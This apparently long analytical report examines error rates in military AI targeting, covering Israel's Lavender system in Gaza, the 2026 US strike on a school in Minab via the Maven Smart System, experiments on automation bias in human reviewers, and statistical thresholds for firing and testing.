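An attack can also target the right person at the wrong place or time. Separate tracking software, including one program called "Where's Daddy?", alerted officers when a marked person seemed to be at home. *Israeli Soldiers Describe How Palestinian Families Came to Be Counted* (2026) recounts a case from *NAZA* in which a father had gone out and left his phone behind. The military bombed the apartment, and a soldier said both of the father's daughters died. Another interviewee described strikes on the homes of several Hamas company commanders, which killed their families while the commanders were out fighting. The 10% error rate doesn't cover such errors, because the identification may have been correct.

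An attack on a correctly identified person can also kill bystanders. The military expected many of these deaths and approved the strikes anyway, so they are not errors in the ordinary sense. But +972 also reports that software miscounted the civilians in targets' homes, so some approvals relied on wrong estimates. The reported 10% error rate includes neither the expected deaths nor the miscounts.

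Suppose an army bombs 100 homes to kill 100 marked men, 90 of whom are members of an armed group. Twenty of the men, including two of the ten marked by mistake, are out at the time. Each home also contains five other people, none of them members, and the bombs kill everyone inside.

| People killed | Number | Does the 10% cover them? |
|---|---|---|
| Members of armed groups | 72 | No, the identification was correct |
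| Men marked by mistake | 8 | Yes |
| Others in the homes of men marked by mistake | 50 | No |
| Others in homes that a member had left | 90 | No |
| Others in homes where a member was present | 360 | No |

The system identified 90% of its targets correctly, but only 72 of the 580 dead, about one in eight, belonged to an armed group. A list with no errors would barely help, because the same strikes would kill 80 members and 500 other people.

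Estimates for the whole war also put civilians well above half of the dead. Israeli officials estimate that two to three civilians were killed for every fighter, which makes civilians 67% to 75% of the dead. La Notizia's *Tot civili per ogni terrorista, il prezzo (in)accettabile dei massacri a Gaza* describes an Israeli intelligence database that listed 8,900 fighters as dead or probably dead in May 2025, out of 53,000 people killed. Counting everyone else as a civilian gives a civilian share of 83%, which is too high if the database missed some fighters. The military did not dispute the numbers in its first reply, but called them incorrect three weeks later. These estimates cover every kind of attack, so they don't measure Lavender's accuracy.

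### What later reporting has confirmed

Much of the apparent confirmation comes from the same people. Asharq Al-Awsat's *Israel Used AI System ‘Lavender’ to Identify Palestinian Potential Targets* states that the Guardian's first report used the same six officers, whose accounts Abraham had shared with the newspaper. The film *NAZA* adds interviewees, but WBOI's *Cloaked in anonymity, Israeli soldiers describe mass civilian killings in 'NAZA'* (2026) notes that much of the film's reporting had already appeared, often under Abraham's name. The Guardian, which produced the film, says its team interviewed more than 100 sources over three years and checked testimony against classified documents, according to Arab News' *‘NAZA’ team spoke to more than 100 sources for film*.

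Independent evidence is stronger for the looser rules on civilian deaths. A New York Times investigation, summarised in Common Dreams' *Israel Accused of Using AI to Pick Iran Targets* (2026), found that mid-ranking officers could risk up to 20 civilian lives in a strike. The Israeli military admits it used numerical thresholds, but says they determined how senior the approving officer had to be. Ben Kimon's *Nearly month after controversy, IDF hits back at ‘NAZA’ film* (2026) reports that the military denies binding directives ever gave automatic permission to put a fixed number of civilians at risk.

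A Washington Post investigation, as summarised by the Jerusalem Post, also found that senior officers had debated the quality of intelligence gathered by AI and whether its recommendations received enough scrutiny. This is some evidence of doubts within the military, but it does not measure Lavender's errors.

The military argues that the people in *NAZA* mostly saw the early intelligence stages and speculated about the rest. This is a reasonable objection to their claims about final approvals, though the Guardian says some of them had taken part in approvals. It is a weak objection to the error rate, because identifying suspects is an early intelligence stage, and the people who worked on it would be best placed to know how often it went wrong.

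Legal analysts have had to rely on the same testimony. In *„Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system“*, an interview from September 2026, the legal researcher Taylor Kate Woodcock and the computer scientist Rainer Rehak conclude that Lavender's use gravely and systematically violated international humanitarian law. They argue that a statistical score can't properly separate civilians from lawful targets, that the army set acceptable numbers of civilian deaths in advance, and that 20 seconds was too short to verify a target as the law requires. The argument is strong if the officers' accounts are true, but the paper behind it relied on investigative journalism with anonymous sources and can't independently confirm the 10% or the 20 seconds.

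Rehak describes Lavender's method as positive-unlabelled learning, in which a program receives confirmed examples of one group, here militants, and treats everyone else as unknown. If he is right, the training data contained no confirmed civilians, so the developers could not have used it to count false alarms and would have needed a manual check like the one the officers described.

No outside body has examined that check, the software or the list. No independent source has established how long officers typically spent on each name, how many marked people the military attacked, or how many of the dead had been misidentified. Human Rights Watch (2024) concluded that four Israeli digital tools used faulty data and inexact approximations, but the military had not answered its detailed questions. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, published by RUSI, a London defence think tank,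 argues that outsiders can't fully judge the claims without access to the systems.

TRT Haber's *Soykırımcı İsrail ordusu, yapay zeka sistemleri ile Gazze'deki kitlesel yıkımını*, from Turkey's strongly partisan state broadcaster, relays a +972 claim that when the military killed someone an algorithm had marked, it recorded that person as a terrorist. If this is true, the military's records would count Lavender's mistakes as successes, and even full access to them might not be enough to establish the error rate. The military says it assesses the results of its strikes and has reviewed hundreds of incidents.

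## The strike on the Minab school in 2026

On the morning of 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war with Iran, two American Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, a city of about 76,000 people near the Strait of Hormuz. They killed more than 150 people, at least 123 of them children. The school stood on land that had once been part of a Revolutionary Guards naval compound, and the main American targeting database still listed the site as military. That record went into the Maven Smart System, the targeting platform that grew out of Project Maven, which then recommended the school as a target for the first day.

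### The strike and the death toll

The most detailed account of the strike itself comes from the UN's Independent International Fact-Finding Mission on Iran, a panel of three outside experts that reported in September 2026. It interviewed 73 people and studied satellite images, videos and munitions. YAC News' *UN investigators conclude the US committed war crimes in strikes on Minab* (2026) reports that the investigators counted seven detonation points across the school and the neighbouring base. The first missile to hit the school struck the lower floor. The second struck the upper floor shortly afterwards, killing many of the children who had moved there.

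Death tolls differ partly because sources count different people. Shalev (2026), in *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran*, gives the Minab prosecutor's total of 156 and breaks it down into 120 pupils, 26 teachers, seven parents, a bus driver and a pharmacy technician. Those add up to 155, and the missing one is probably a teacher's unborn child, whom the Iranian news agency Mehr News includes in a similar list in *اعتراف آمریکاییها به قتلعام کودکان میناب*. Shalev also gives an independent count of 157, including 123 children. That figure may be higher than the prosecutor's 120 because it includes children who were not pupils.

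Other totals are higher. In March, Iranian authorities told the New York Times that the attack had killed at least 175 people, "including scores of civilians", in the wording of Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026), which leaves room for military dead at the base next door. A total of 168 also circulated widely. *‘Justice Delayed Is Justice Denied’* (2026), from the Iranian daily Kayhan, says the UN's human rights chief used it for pupils, teachers, other staff and relatives together, while UNICEF used it for girls alone. ARY News' *Pentagon initial report holds US military responsible for Iran school attack* (2026) reported 168 pupils plus 14 teachers. If the detailed lists are right, the last two versions are wrong, probably because someone mistook a total for a count of pupils.

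Most of these figures come from Iranian officials, as does the UN mission's total of more than 150, according to The Straits Times' *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran*. Human Rights Watch could immediately match some of the names on the published lists to details on body bags and coffins.

### What the evidence is worth

The satellite images are the easiest evidence for outsiders to check. BBC's *UN human rights chief calls on US to conclude probe* cites a Reuters analysis that found a wall between the school and the base in mid-2015 and painted murals in 2018. ARY News dates the barrier and a separate school entrance to 2016, and a Bloomberg investigation found the work complete by 2017. The dates may differ because an image shows only that the wall existed by the day it was taken. All three put the wall at least eight years before the strike. American analysts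 could have seen these features, but the images don't show what the analysts looked at.

The UN mission has better evidence about what happened in Minab than about what happened at US Central Command (Centcom), which carried out the attack. It wrote to the US government three times and got no reply, so it had to infer what American planners knew. It concluded that the attackers had aimed at the school building, which is convincing given two direct hits. But this doesn't show that the planners knew it was a school, because they would also have aimed at the building if they had believed it was a naval office.

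The mission also found that the United States had acted recklessly, meaning that it knew of a substantial risk of hitting a civilian building and attacked anyway. It based this finding on the failure to update and verify the intelligence and, according to Truthout's *UN Inquiry Finds US Strike on Minab, Iran, That Killed 123 Children*, on statements by President Trump and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth that dismissed practices for protecting civilians. Those statements are evidence of the leadership's attitudes, but they don't show what anyone at Centcom knew about this building.

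The mission found "reasonable grounds to believe" that the strike was a war crime. This is a lower standard than a criminal court would use, and the Hindustan Times notes that the mission's report is not binding. But the report is hard to dismiss as partisan, because the mission also found that Iran's authorities had committed crimes against humanity against protesters. A White House spokeswoman, quoted in Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike*, replied that the UN Human Rights Council had "accomplished nothing for human rights", which doesn't address the evidence.

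The Pentagon's inquiry should be the best source, since its investigators could interview the people involved and read the records. The public knows about it mainly through unnamed officials who spoke to Bloomberg for the September investigation, published in the Los Angeles Times as *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school*. These officials took part in the inquiry, but they chose what to reveal, and outsiders can't check their accounts. The military has conceded very little on the record. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Centcom, said in May that the inquiry had "correlated" the strike with an American missile. ARY News wrongly reported in March that the Pentagon had accepted responsibility, when the report was based on a leaked preliminary finding.

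The Pentagon does not appear to have published its report. Officials said in September that it had been nearly complete for several months. In October, The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* reported that Hegseth's advisers wanted to hold it back until after the elections at the earliest, while a Pentagon official said the investigation was continuing. On 22 November, the Russian site 72news.ru, summarising an article in The Atlantic, still described the causes of the strike as undisclosed (*Хуситы атаковали нефтеперерабатывающий завод в Саудовской Аравии*, 2026).

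A provision in the House's defence bill would require the Pentagon to send the report to the armed services committee within 30 days of completing it. But the Pentagon decides when the report is complete, and the report might still not be published after the committee receives it.

### How the school stayed on the list

The table follows the wrong record from the original classification to the strike. "Officials" means the unnamed officials whom Bloomberg interviewed.

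| When | What happened | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Years before the strike | US intelligence classified the compound as a Revolutionary Guards facility | Officials |
| By 2015–2018 | A wall separated the school from the base, and a football pitch, play markings and murals appeared | Public satellite images |
| 2019 | An analyst noticed changes and recorded them in a system with no link to the main targeting database | Officials |
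| 2019–2026 | Nobody corrected the main database | Officials |
| Late February 2026 | The site entered Maven and became a recommended first-day target | Officials |
| Before the strike | Staff did much of the work on target lists in minutes, and no civilian-harm specialist reviewed the site | Officials |
| 28 February 2026 | Two Tomahawks hit the school | Video, munitions analysis, UN interviews, officials |

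The classification was probably correct when someone first entered it. It became wrong because nobody updated the record when the site changed. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a database contains 1,000 correctly identified military sites and that 1% of them change to civilian use each year. After one year, 10 records will be wrong. After eight years without checks, 1,000 × (1 − 0.99⁸), or about 77, will be wrong. A test of the database on the day of entry would have found no errors, so a targeting record needs a date as well as a label.

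The 2019 note shows that part of American intelligence had noticed the changes almost seven years before the strike. The information did not reach planners who relied on the main database, because the two systems did not share it.

It is less clear which images the planners used. NDTV's *An AI 'Kill Chain' Was Behind US Strikes On Iranian School* cites a New York Times report from June that targeting officials had relied on seven-year-old satellite images that did not show the school. But images from around 2019 should have shown the wall and the playground. The images may have been older than reported or too coarse. They may also have shown the building clearly without anyone recognising it as a school, in which case newer images alone might not have helped.

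Press TV's *US ignored intelligence warnings before triple-tap strike on Minab school* (2026) relays a CNN report from July that senior commanders had bypassed database warnings about outdated intelligence on targets in Iran. If confirmed, this would change the diagnosis, because it would mean that a safeguard against stale data existed and people overrode it. But Press TV is an Iranian state outlet with an obvious interest in the story, and its summary refers to targets in Iran generally, so it doesn't establish that a warning appeared beside the Minab record.

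According to The Straits Times, the UN mission reported that the United States had relied on intelligence suggesting that a senior Iranian commander was at the site, without properly verifying it. This could have been a second mistake, in addition to the old classification.

Once the record was in Maven, its label probably affected how urgent the target looked. According to the Arms Control Association, commanders can have the system list targets by type, such as radar stations or missile batteries, and rank them by strategic importance. Centcom had put the Revolutionary Guards' naval division high on its list because it wanted to paralyse Iran's forces before they could respond, so a building labelled as part of that division would tend to rank high. In earlier conflicts, staff had taken hours to prepare lists of proposed targets and judge how they fitted an operation's aims. Before the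 attack on Iran, they used Maven to do much of this in several minutes.

### What part AI played

In March, some officials told the New York Times that the error was "unlikely to have been the result of new technology" and blamed human error in wartime. In September, officials involved in the inquiry told Bloomberg that some Centcom staff had relied too much on the AI in Maven, expecting it to flag outdated or inconsistent intelligence.

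The two explanations are compatible. People created the record and failed to correct it, and others may then have failed to check it because they thought the software would. This would be a form of automation bias in which people don't act because no alert appears. The officials could not explain where the staff got the idea that Maven made such checks.

This evidence does not show that image recognition failed, because no published account reports that a model examined a picture of the school and labelled it as military. The known wrong label came from a database. The figures for how often Maven recognises a tank therefore have no bearing on Minab. Even a perfect detector of buildings would only have confirmed a building at those coordinates. NDTV's headline, which puts an "AI 'kill chain'" behind the strike, goes further than the officials did.

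The software played some part, because Maven quickly moved a wrong record from a database to a list of recommended targets. By combining inputs in one picture, it could also easily give users the impression that many sources supported a target. If the classification came from a single database, the other inputs were not evidence for it.

More than 120 House Democrats wrote to Hegseth on 12 March to ask what part AI, including Maven, had played in identifying the school as a target. The Pentagon declined to answer publicly, citing the investigation. If the system keeps logs, they should show which record put the school on the target list and whether anyone opened a recent image of it.

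### Whose job it was to catch old data

Palantir told Bloomberg that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies". It also said there was no evidence that its software was at fault. Two people familiar with its contracts agreed that the government is primarily responsible for the quality of the data, but said that people who use such tools often develop working assumptions that differ from the contract.

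Palantir is right about the data, since the government owned the record and failed to correct it. Its defence is weaker on what users expected. A company that knows its customers are relying on a check its product doesn't perform ought to tell them or build the check. It isn't publicly known whether Palantir knew. Several former senior military officials work for the company, some with high-level security clearances at Centcom's headquarters, so it had people close enough to notice, although their role was to keep the software running.

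This dispute changes little under the law of war. Human Rights Watch points out that an attacking force must do everything feasible to verify that a target is military. A contract can't transfer that duty to a software company, even if it settles who pays for cleaning up a database.

After the strike, Palantir added functions to Maven that re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies or reasons to rule the target out. A person familiar with the work told Bloomberg that the functions had already caught some anomalies. They may be useful, but the account gives no figures for how many anomalies they caught, how many outdated records they miss, or how many good records they flag by mistake.

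They also can't compare a record with information they can't reach, which would still include the 2019 note unless someone has since connected the system that held it. And they may encourage the habit the officials complained about. Staff who expected Maven to catch stale data were apparently wrong in February, but they are now partly right, so they have more reason to stop checking for themselves.

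### Would more time or another review have helped?

The Pentagon had expanded its civilian-harm teams under President Biden, after the Kabul drone strike of 2021. Their specialists map the civilian surroundings of a target, assess whether noncombatants are likely to be there and propose less dangerous ways to attack. Their review was not mandatory, but it had become routine. Hegseth dismantled most of the teams. People with direct knowledge told Bloomberg that the cuts removed about 90% of the staff from several teams, left fewer than 20 people and reduced Centcom's team from ten members to one.

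A review of that kind would have had a good chance of catching the error. The school operated openly next to a base that was a target, so anyone mapping nearby civilian buildings from recent sources would probably have found it. The officials, however, said it was unclear whether the review would have raised questions about the site. They blamed both the cuts and a decision to leave the team out of planning. If the team was being left out, even a full team of ten might not have been asked to look at Minab.

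A slower process would have helped only if planners had used the extra time to look at newer evidence. They might instead have read the same record more carefully. The wrong classification survived for almost seven years after the analyst's note, during which nobody was rushing to finalise a first-day target list.

Checking the targets against recent satellite images need not have taken long. At ten minutes per target, one analyst could check 1,000 targets in about 167 hours, and twenty analysts could do it in a little over eight. Some would miss things, but the school had a football pitch and brightly painted walls, which are unusual for a naval base.

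A full civilian-harm review takes much more work. If each target took two hours, one specialist working ten hours a day would need 200 days to review the list, and a team of ten would need 20 days. The one remaining specialist could not have reviewed every target but could have started with the sites that had the oldest images.

The Minab site was a fixed target, so planners could have checked it weeks earlier and again shortly before the launch. Commanders had a military reason for speed, since a sudden attack gives the enemy less time to disperse or shoot back, but this mainly justifies striking many targets at once, not rushing the checks beforehand. Laurie Blank, a special counsel at the Pentagon under Biden, told Bloomberg that rushing to hit planned targets is different from responding under attack, particularly in a war that a country starts by choice.

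### Why one known error gives no error rate

Nobody has publicly checked all of the 1,000 or more targets of the first 24 hours, so one known error is not enough to establish an error rate. Dividing that error by the number of targets gives about 0.1%, but this assumes that all the other targets were correct.

The strike on Minab attracted attention because so many children died. If another missile destroyed an empty warehouse that the Revolutionary Guards had sold years before, few people outside the neighbourhood might hear of it. Known errors are therefore mostly the ones with terrible consequences, and they could be a small share of the total.

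The number of known errors is also debatable. On the same day, a missile strike on a sports complex and homes in Lamerd killed 22 civilians, according to YAC News. The UN mission attributed it to the United States, while Centcom said in March that it had not launched any strikes into the city that day. Counting Lamerd would double the number of errors, but it might be a different kind of error. The mission called the attack indiscriminate regardless of its intended target, so it did not need to find that anyone had put the wrong building on a target list.

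Official totals don't help establish the error rate. On 8 April, four weeks after the New York Times reported the military's own preliminary finding about the school, the White House claimed that every target American forces had struck so far was a legitimate military target.

Investigators could estimate the error rate by choosing 300 of the first day's targets at random and establishing what each site was being used for when it was struck. If three were civilian, the estimated error rate would be 1%, with a 95% range of roughly 0.2% to 2.9%. For 1,000 targets, that would be roughly 2 to 29 errors. Outsiders could do some of this work with commercial satellite images, but they would first need the list of targets.

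## How well human approval catches machine errors

Armed forces usually answer concerns about machine error by saying that a person makes the final decision. How much that person helps depends on how many of the machine's mistakes they catch and how many of its correct recommendations they reject. Most of the public evidence comes from experiments, few of which have tested soldiers.

### The nine-country experiment

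*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023; journal version 2024) reports the largest of these experiments, with about 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants learned to tell their own country's military aircraft from an enemy's by the shape of the wings and tail. After five practice rounds, they had 10 or 7 seconds to identify each of ten aircraft with some of these features hidden. In most rounds, a supposed teammate, either an AI or a human analyst, then gave advice, and participants could change their answer. The researchers described the adviser as either extensively tested or still in testing, but in both cases they chose at random whether its advice was right.

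Participants changed their answers 23% of the time. This figure includes changes for the better, so it is not a rate of automation bias. It also covers rounds in which the adviser agreed with them. Random advice would contradict the first answer about half the time, so if people rarely changed an answer that the adviser supported, they changed their answer in roughly 46% of disagreements.

Experience with AI had a modest effect on how often people changed their answers to match its advice. The rate was about 20% among those who knew least about AI, 25% among those with a middling background and 16% among those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn take this to mean that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in AI. A lower rate doesn't by itself prove better judgment, but they also have some evidence that judgment improved with experience. Among people who had done badly in practice, the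 share of changes that were improvements rose from around 50% to nearly 70% as their AI background increased.

Participants identified only 53% of the practice aircraft correctly, when guessing would have given 50%. Many could barely do the task, so it was reasonable for them to follow a supposedly well-tested adviser.

### Cadets, sonar operators and a talking robot

Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to 236 West Point cadets in May 2025 and compared them with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. In the easier rounds, where everyone could check the advice against the picture, cadets followed wrong AI advice about 8% of the time and the comparison group about 18%, after adjusting for differences such as age and practice scores.

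This result is encouraging, but military training may not explain it. The cadets were already much better at the task, getting 77% correct during practice against 52% for the comparison group, and statistical adjustment may not fully remove that advantage. They also took the test three years later, when AI tools were more familiar.

The study also reports that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of rounds. This figure probably misleads by making human approval look very wasteful, because it seems to include rounds in which the AI agreed with a cadet who was already right and kept the same answer. The analysis covers 516 rounds for the cadets, close to the expected number of easy rounds with any AI advice (236 × 5 × 4/9 ≈ 524).

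Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, found that people deferred to a machine even more often. In each of 12 rounds of their first experiment, 135 people saw eight pictures for about two-thirds of a second each, with symbols marking them as enemy or civilian. One picture then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to remember whether it was enemy or civilian. A humanlike robot agreed or disagreed with them at random before they decided whether to fire a missile at the pictured target.

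When the robot disagreed, people changed their identification 58% of the time. Their first answers were right 72% of the time, but their final answers after a disagreement were right only 54% of the time. If their first answers were equally good in all rounds, these figures imply that they gave up about 53% of their correct answers and 72% of their wrong ones, so they could still tell good objections from bad ones to some extent. They had unlimited time to decide but no evidence to check, because the symbol had gone. Holbrook and colleagues did not intend the task to copy real military procedure. It most closely resembles the position of a reviewer who has no information except the machine's opinion.

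The most realistic of the four tests is in Smith, Kracinovich and colleagues (2025), *Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition from automatic target cuing*. Thirty-six active-duty personnel trained for the job searched sonar scans of the sea floor for threats during more than 24 hours without sleep. They worked one session alert and unaided, then three with an aid that highlighted possible threats but sometimes missed one or highlighted something harmless. With the aid, their detection accuracy held up as they tired, but their confidence became a worse guide to whether they were right, which matters because commanders use those confidence ratings to decide what to send to investigate. Nobody worked tired without the aid, so the study can't show how much it helped.

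Psychologists have known since the 1990s that people can trust automated aids too much. In a 1999 experiment with a simulated flight task, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found that people with a mostly reliable aid monitored their instruments worse than people without one. People can also trust an aid too little. Smith and colleagues describe a simulated drone task in which operators became less responsive to alerts when the system had a high false alarm rate.

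What people say about their own trust is weaker evidence, because people who have followed a machine blindly might not say so, or even know it. In *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of military decisions with moral stakes, none of the participants with a robot adviser mentioned following it blindly.

### From a survey to a crew under attack

None of these participants thought a missile was coming towards them. A real crew could check less carefully because of fear and noise, or more carefully because of training and responsibility, and these experiments don't measure which effect is larger.

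Other differences suggest that the aircraft and robot experiments overstate how well people would do in the field. Participants gave their own answer before they saw the advice, whereas a Patriot operator or someone reviewing a target list usually sees the machine's answer first. Participants also saw only ten rounds of unreliable advice, while real systems are nearly always right and an operator may see a year of correct alerts. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people make more automation-bias errors with a consistently accurate aid than with one whose accuracy varies.

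Participants also worked alone, whereas on the Vincennes and the Gettysburg, errors spread from one person to another, and people who had the right answer failed to communicate it.

### What a reviewer adds

Suppose that a system proposes 1,000 targets, of which 100 are wrong. A reviewer catches half of the wrong ones and rejects 5% of the right ones:

right targets approved = 900 × 0.95 = 855

wrong targets approved = 100 × 0.5 = 50

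error rate = 50 / 905 ≈ 5.5%

The review nearly halves the error rate, but it also rejects 45 real targets. In a planned campaign, there is usually time to check those 45 again. If they were missiles heading for a ship, the review would probably do more harm than good.

The calculation assumes that the reviewer can recognise any kind of error. Suppose instead that the software misread good data for 40 of the 100 wrong targets, and that for the other 60 the data itself was wrong, like the old database record behind the Minab strike. A reviewer who sees only the machine's data might still catch half of the 40. But the 60 look exactly like correct targets, so the reviewer rejects only 5% of them, or three. That leaves 20 + 57 = 77 wrong targets.

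| Review | Right targets approved | Wrong targets approved | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 900 | 100 | 10% |
| One reviewer with independent sources | 855 | 50 | 5.5% |
| One reviewer with only the machine's data | 855 | 77 | 8.3% |
| Two reviewers in turn with only the machine's data | 812 | 64 | 7.3% |

Two reviewers looking at the same screen are worse at catching machine errors than one reviewer with independent sources, and they reject nearly twice as many real targets. Even this result assumes that the second reviewer ignores the first one's opinion.

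Improving a machine can also make its reviewers less likely to catch its errors, because they come to trust it more. Suppose engineers reduce the wrong targets from 100 to 50, but the reviewer now catches only a fifth of them instead of half. Halving the machine's errors then reduces the number of wrong targets approved by only a fifth, from 50 to 40.

### When people do worse than machines

Human approval looks like an even weaker safeguard when people make more mistakes than the machine. Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026) describes DASH-3, a test in autumn 2025 with American, Canadian and British personnel. They had an hour to solve problems such as planning an airstrike or protecting a drifting ship. The Air Force judged 48% of their plans viable, compared with 97% for the best of several AI tools.

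The comparison favoured the software, because the organisers deliberately chose unfamiliar problems and put people under stress, while the company behind the best tool had reworked all the briefing data so that its software could read it. The 97% figure also applies only to the best tool, and making a plan is a different task from identifying a target. But unfamiliar problems and stress are common in war, so the human result is still worrying.

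An earlier round, DASH-2, shows why reviewing such plans is hard. AI tools produced ten plans in about eight seconds, while people took 16 minutes to produce three. According to a general quoted in Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025), not all of the AI plans would have worked. Their errors were subtle, such as choosing the wrong sensor for the weather, so a reviewer would need expertise to notice them. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy* reports that the software was as accurate as people and that two companies each produced more than 6,000 solutions in an hour. A person who spent one minute on each solution would need 100 hours to check 6,000.

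Operators can also come to trust a tool quickly. According to Henley, in *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, operators in DASH-3 were sceptical at first but trusted the tools more as they used them. More trust is good for the tool that scored 97%, but the Air Force did not publish scores for the others.

Some decisions, such as most ballistic missile engagements, leave no time for review, so people have to do their checking in advance, when they set the limits on automatic fire.

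### Patriot crews and Aegis crews

The US Army's Patriot and the US Navy's Aegis provide a rough natural experiment on human control. In a 2024 comparison for CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, Kahn and colleagues show that the two systems have nearly equivalent automatic functions but that the services use them very differently. Army guidance from 2002 made automatic engagement the default for Patriot. On Aegis ships, several qualified sailors take part in identifying a track, and they can do it manually even when the system is in an automatic mode.

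The comparison supports the claim that an organisation can teach its people to trust a machine too much. In some of the 2003 incidents, a Patriot crew trained to trust the system approved the computer's mistake. A 2019 report cited by Brookings found that the operator in the F/A-18 case approved the shot "without independent scrutiny" of the available information, although other accounts of that launch differ.

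The Navy's approach also failed, on the Vincennes. Kahn and colleagues say Aegis identified an airliner and the crew did not accept it. That is slightly overstated, because an operator applied the label, and the crew misread correct data more than they overruled it. The Gettysburg shot down an American fighter a month after the comparison came out. A handful of accidents can't establish which service's approach is safer, especially without a count of the friendly aircraft each service correctly left alone.

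### Remedies

Telling people how reliable a system is can change their behaviour. In the West Point study, cadets changed their answers 8.5% of the time when the adviser was described as well tested, against 4.6% when it was not, while civilians of the same age hardly reacted. Both advisers were wrong equally often, so the cadets were responding sensibly to a false label. Showing a confidence figure therefore helps only if it is accurate for the conditions in which people use the system.

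Explaining to operators when a system fails may be more useful. In *Meaningful Communication but not Superficial Anthropomorphism Facilitates Human-Automation Trust Calibration*, 98 students identified ships through a simulated periscope with the help of an automated aid. The aid was always right in clear weather, right half the time in haze and always wrong in fog, though real systems rarely fail in such a regular pattern. Meaningful communication helped the students match their trust to the aid's reliability, but superficial human features did not.

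Independent checking is the best-supported way for people to catch machine errors. A 2025 review by Romeo and Conti, cited in the West Point study, found that the most effective designs make people engage critically with the machine's output and verify it independently. Explanations that are simplistic or hard to follow can increase misplaced trust. But keeping a reviewer independent may be difficult. *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases* describes civilian experiments in which people who had worked with a biased AI kept making its errors after the researchers took it away. To keep checks independent, a force could have some reviewers judge a sample of targets without ever seeing the machine's answer.

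People stop searching sooner when what they are looking for is rare, so planting errors could keep reviewers searching for longer. Airport security already does something similar by inserting fake images of weapons into X-ray scans. Planting errors would also measure the catch rate, which the public accounts of Maven, Lavender and Minab don't give. If a reviewer caught 50 of 100 planted errors, the true catch rate would probably be between 40% and 60%. Someone would have to make sure that no planted target reached a pilot, so exercises are a safer place to start than live operations.

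The evidence here for limiting how many targets each person reviews is indirect. The sonar operators' confidence became less reliable as they tired, and one officer reported spending 20 seconds on each of Lavender's names, which is too short to check much. A limit slows the process unless commanders add reviewers, so commanders would have to enforce it when they most want more targets.

On-screen warnings may not be enough to stop people from relying too much on software. Kahn and colleagues give the example of Tesla, which added alerts to two million cars in December 2023 because drivers were relying too much on its driver-assistance software. The American road safety regulator opened a new investigation four months later. For military systems, Kahn and colleagues recommend qualification standards that test whether users understand what the software can and can't do.

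Uncrewed weapons offer another way to gain time. Larry Lewis, who wrote the 2019 report cited by Brookings, suggests moving a drone closer to check whether a threat is real, instead of firing early to protect the drone. The force would lose some drones this way. This approach would not help a ship's crew facing an incoming missile, but it could help establish whether a truck below a drone is carrying soldiers or farm workers.

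## How error rates enter tests, rules and decisions to deploy

Even a commander who knew exactly how likely an object was to be hostile would have to decide how likely is enough to justify shooting. The answer depends on the cost of each mistake. Let p be the probability that the object is hostile, C_false the cost of shooting at a harmless object, and C_miss the cost of leaving a hostile one alone. Shooting has the lower expected cost when

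p × C_miss > (1 − p) × C_false

which rearranges to

p > C_false / (C_false + C_miss)

If missing a threat and firing wrongly are equally bad, the threshold for firing is a 50% probability that the target is a threat. If missing a threat is nine times as bad as a wrongful shot, the threshold is 10%.

### A ship and a building

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a missile which reaches a ship kills 40 sailors on average, and that an unidentified contact is either such a missile or a friendly fighter with a crew of two. Counting only deaths, the ship should shoot if the probability that the contact is a missile exceeds 2 / (2 + 40), or about 4.8%. It should therefore shoot even at a contact that is 95% likely to be friendly. If the fighter is replaced by an airliner with 290 people aboard and nothing else changes, the threshold rises to 290 / (290 + 40), or about 88%.

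In the earlier example based on the Gettysburg, a faulty IFF system got no reply from ten friendly jets and one missile. Each contact had a 9% chance of being the missile, which is above the rule's 4.8% threshold, so under the rule the ship should fire at all 11. That would kill about 20 friendly aviators to save 40 sailors. The arithmetic is right, but the rule includes only two options, shooting now and never shooting, and a crew with a minute to spare could call the jets by radio first.

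For a planned strike, the costs usually point the other way. Suppose a building on a target list is either a naval office or a school. Leaving the office alone would cost two lives on average, while bombing the school would kill 100 people. The threshold is 100 / 102, or about 98%, so an analyst who is 99% sure could approve the strike. Now suppose that a one-day check would recognise a school 90% of the time and never reject a real office, but that the delay would cost 0.1 lives on average if the office is real:

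expected deaths if they strike now = 0.01 × 100 = 1

expected deaths if they check first = 0.01 × 0.1 × 100 + 0.99 × 0.1 ≈ 0.2

Checking first is about five times better, even though the analyst was already sure enough to strike.

The rule also needs a well-calibrated p, which few crews have, and someone has to decide how much weight to give each kind of error. An attacker who gives little weight to foreign civilians will get a low threshold from the same formula. The law of war limits this choice. Under Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty, an attacker in doubt about whether a school is being used for military purposes must presume that it isn't, however valuable the target would be. The United States has not ratified it.

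### What a test can prove

Low error rates are hard to prove. Suppose that a system wrongly engages a harmless aircraft with probability r in each trial. The chance that it gets through n independent trials without an error is (1 − r)ⁿ. Statisticians usually take as the upper bound the value of r at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − r)ⁿ = 0.05

r ≈ 3 / n

Showing that the rate is below 1 in 10,000 therefore takes about 30,000 trials without an error. If one error occurs, it takes about 47,000. The last column below applies each bound to the 41,000 friendly flights the coalition flew over Iraq in 2003, assuming that each flight encounters the system once.

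| Trials without an error | 95% upper bound on the error rate | Wrongful engagements at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | 3,900 |
| 300 | 1% | 410 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 41 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 4 |

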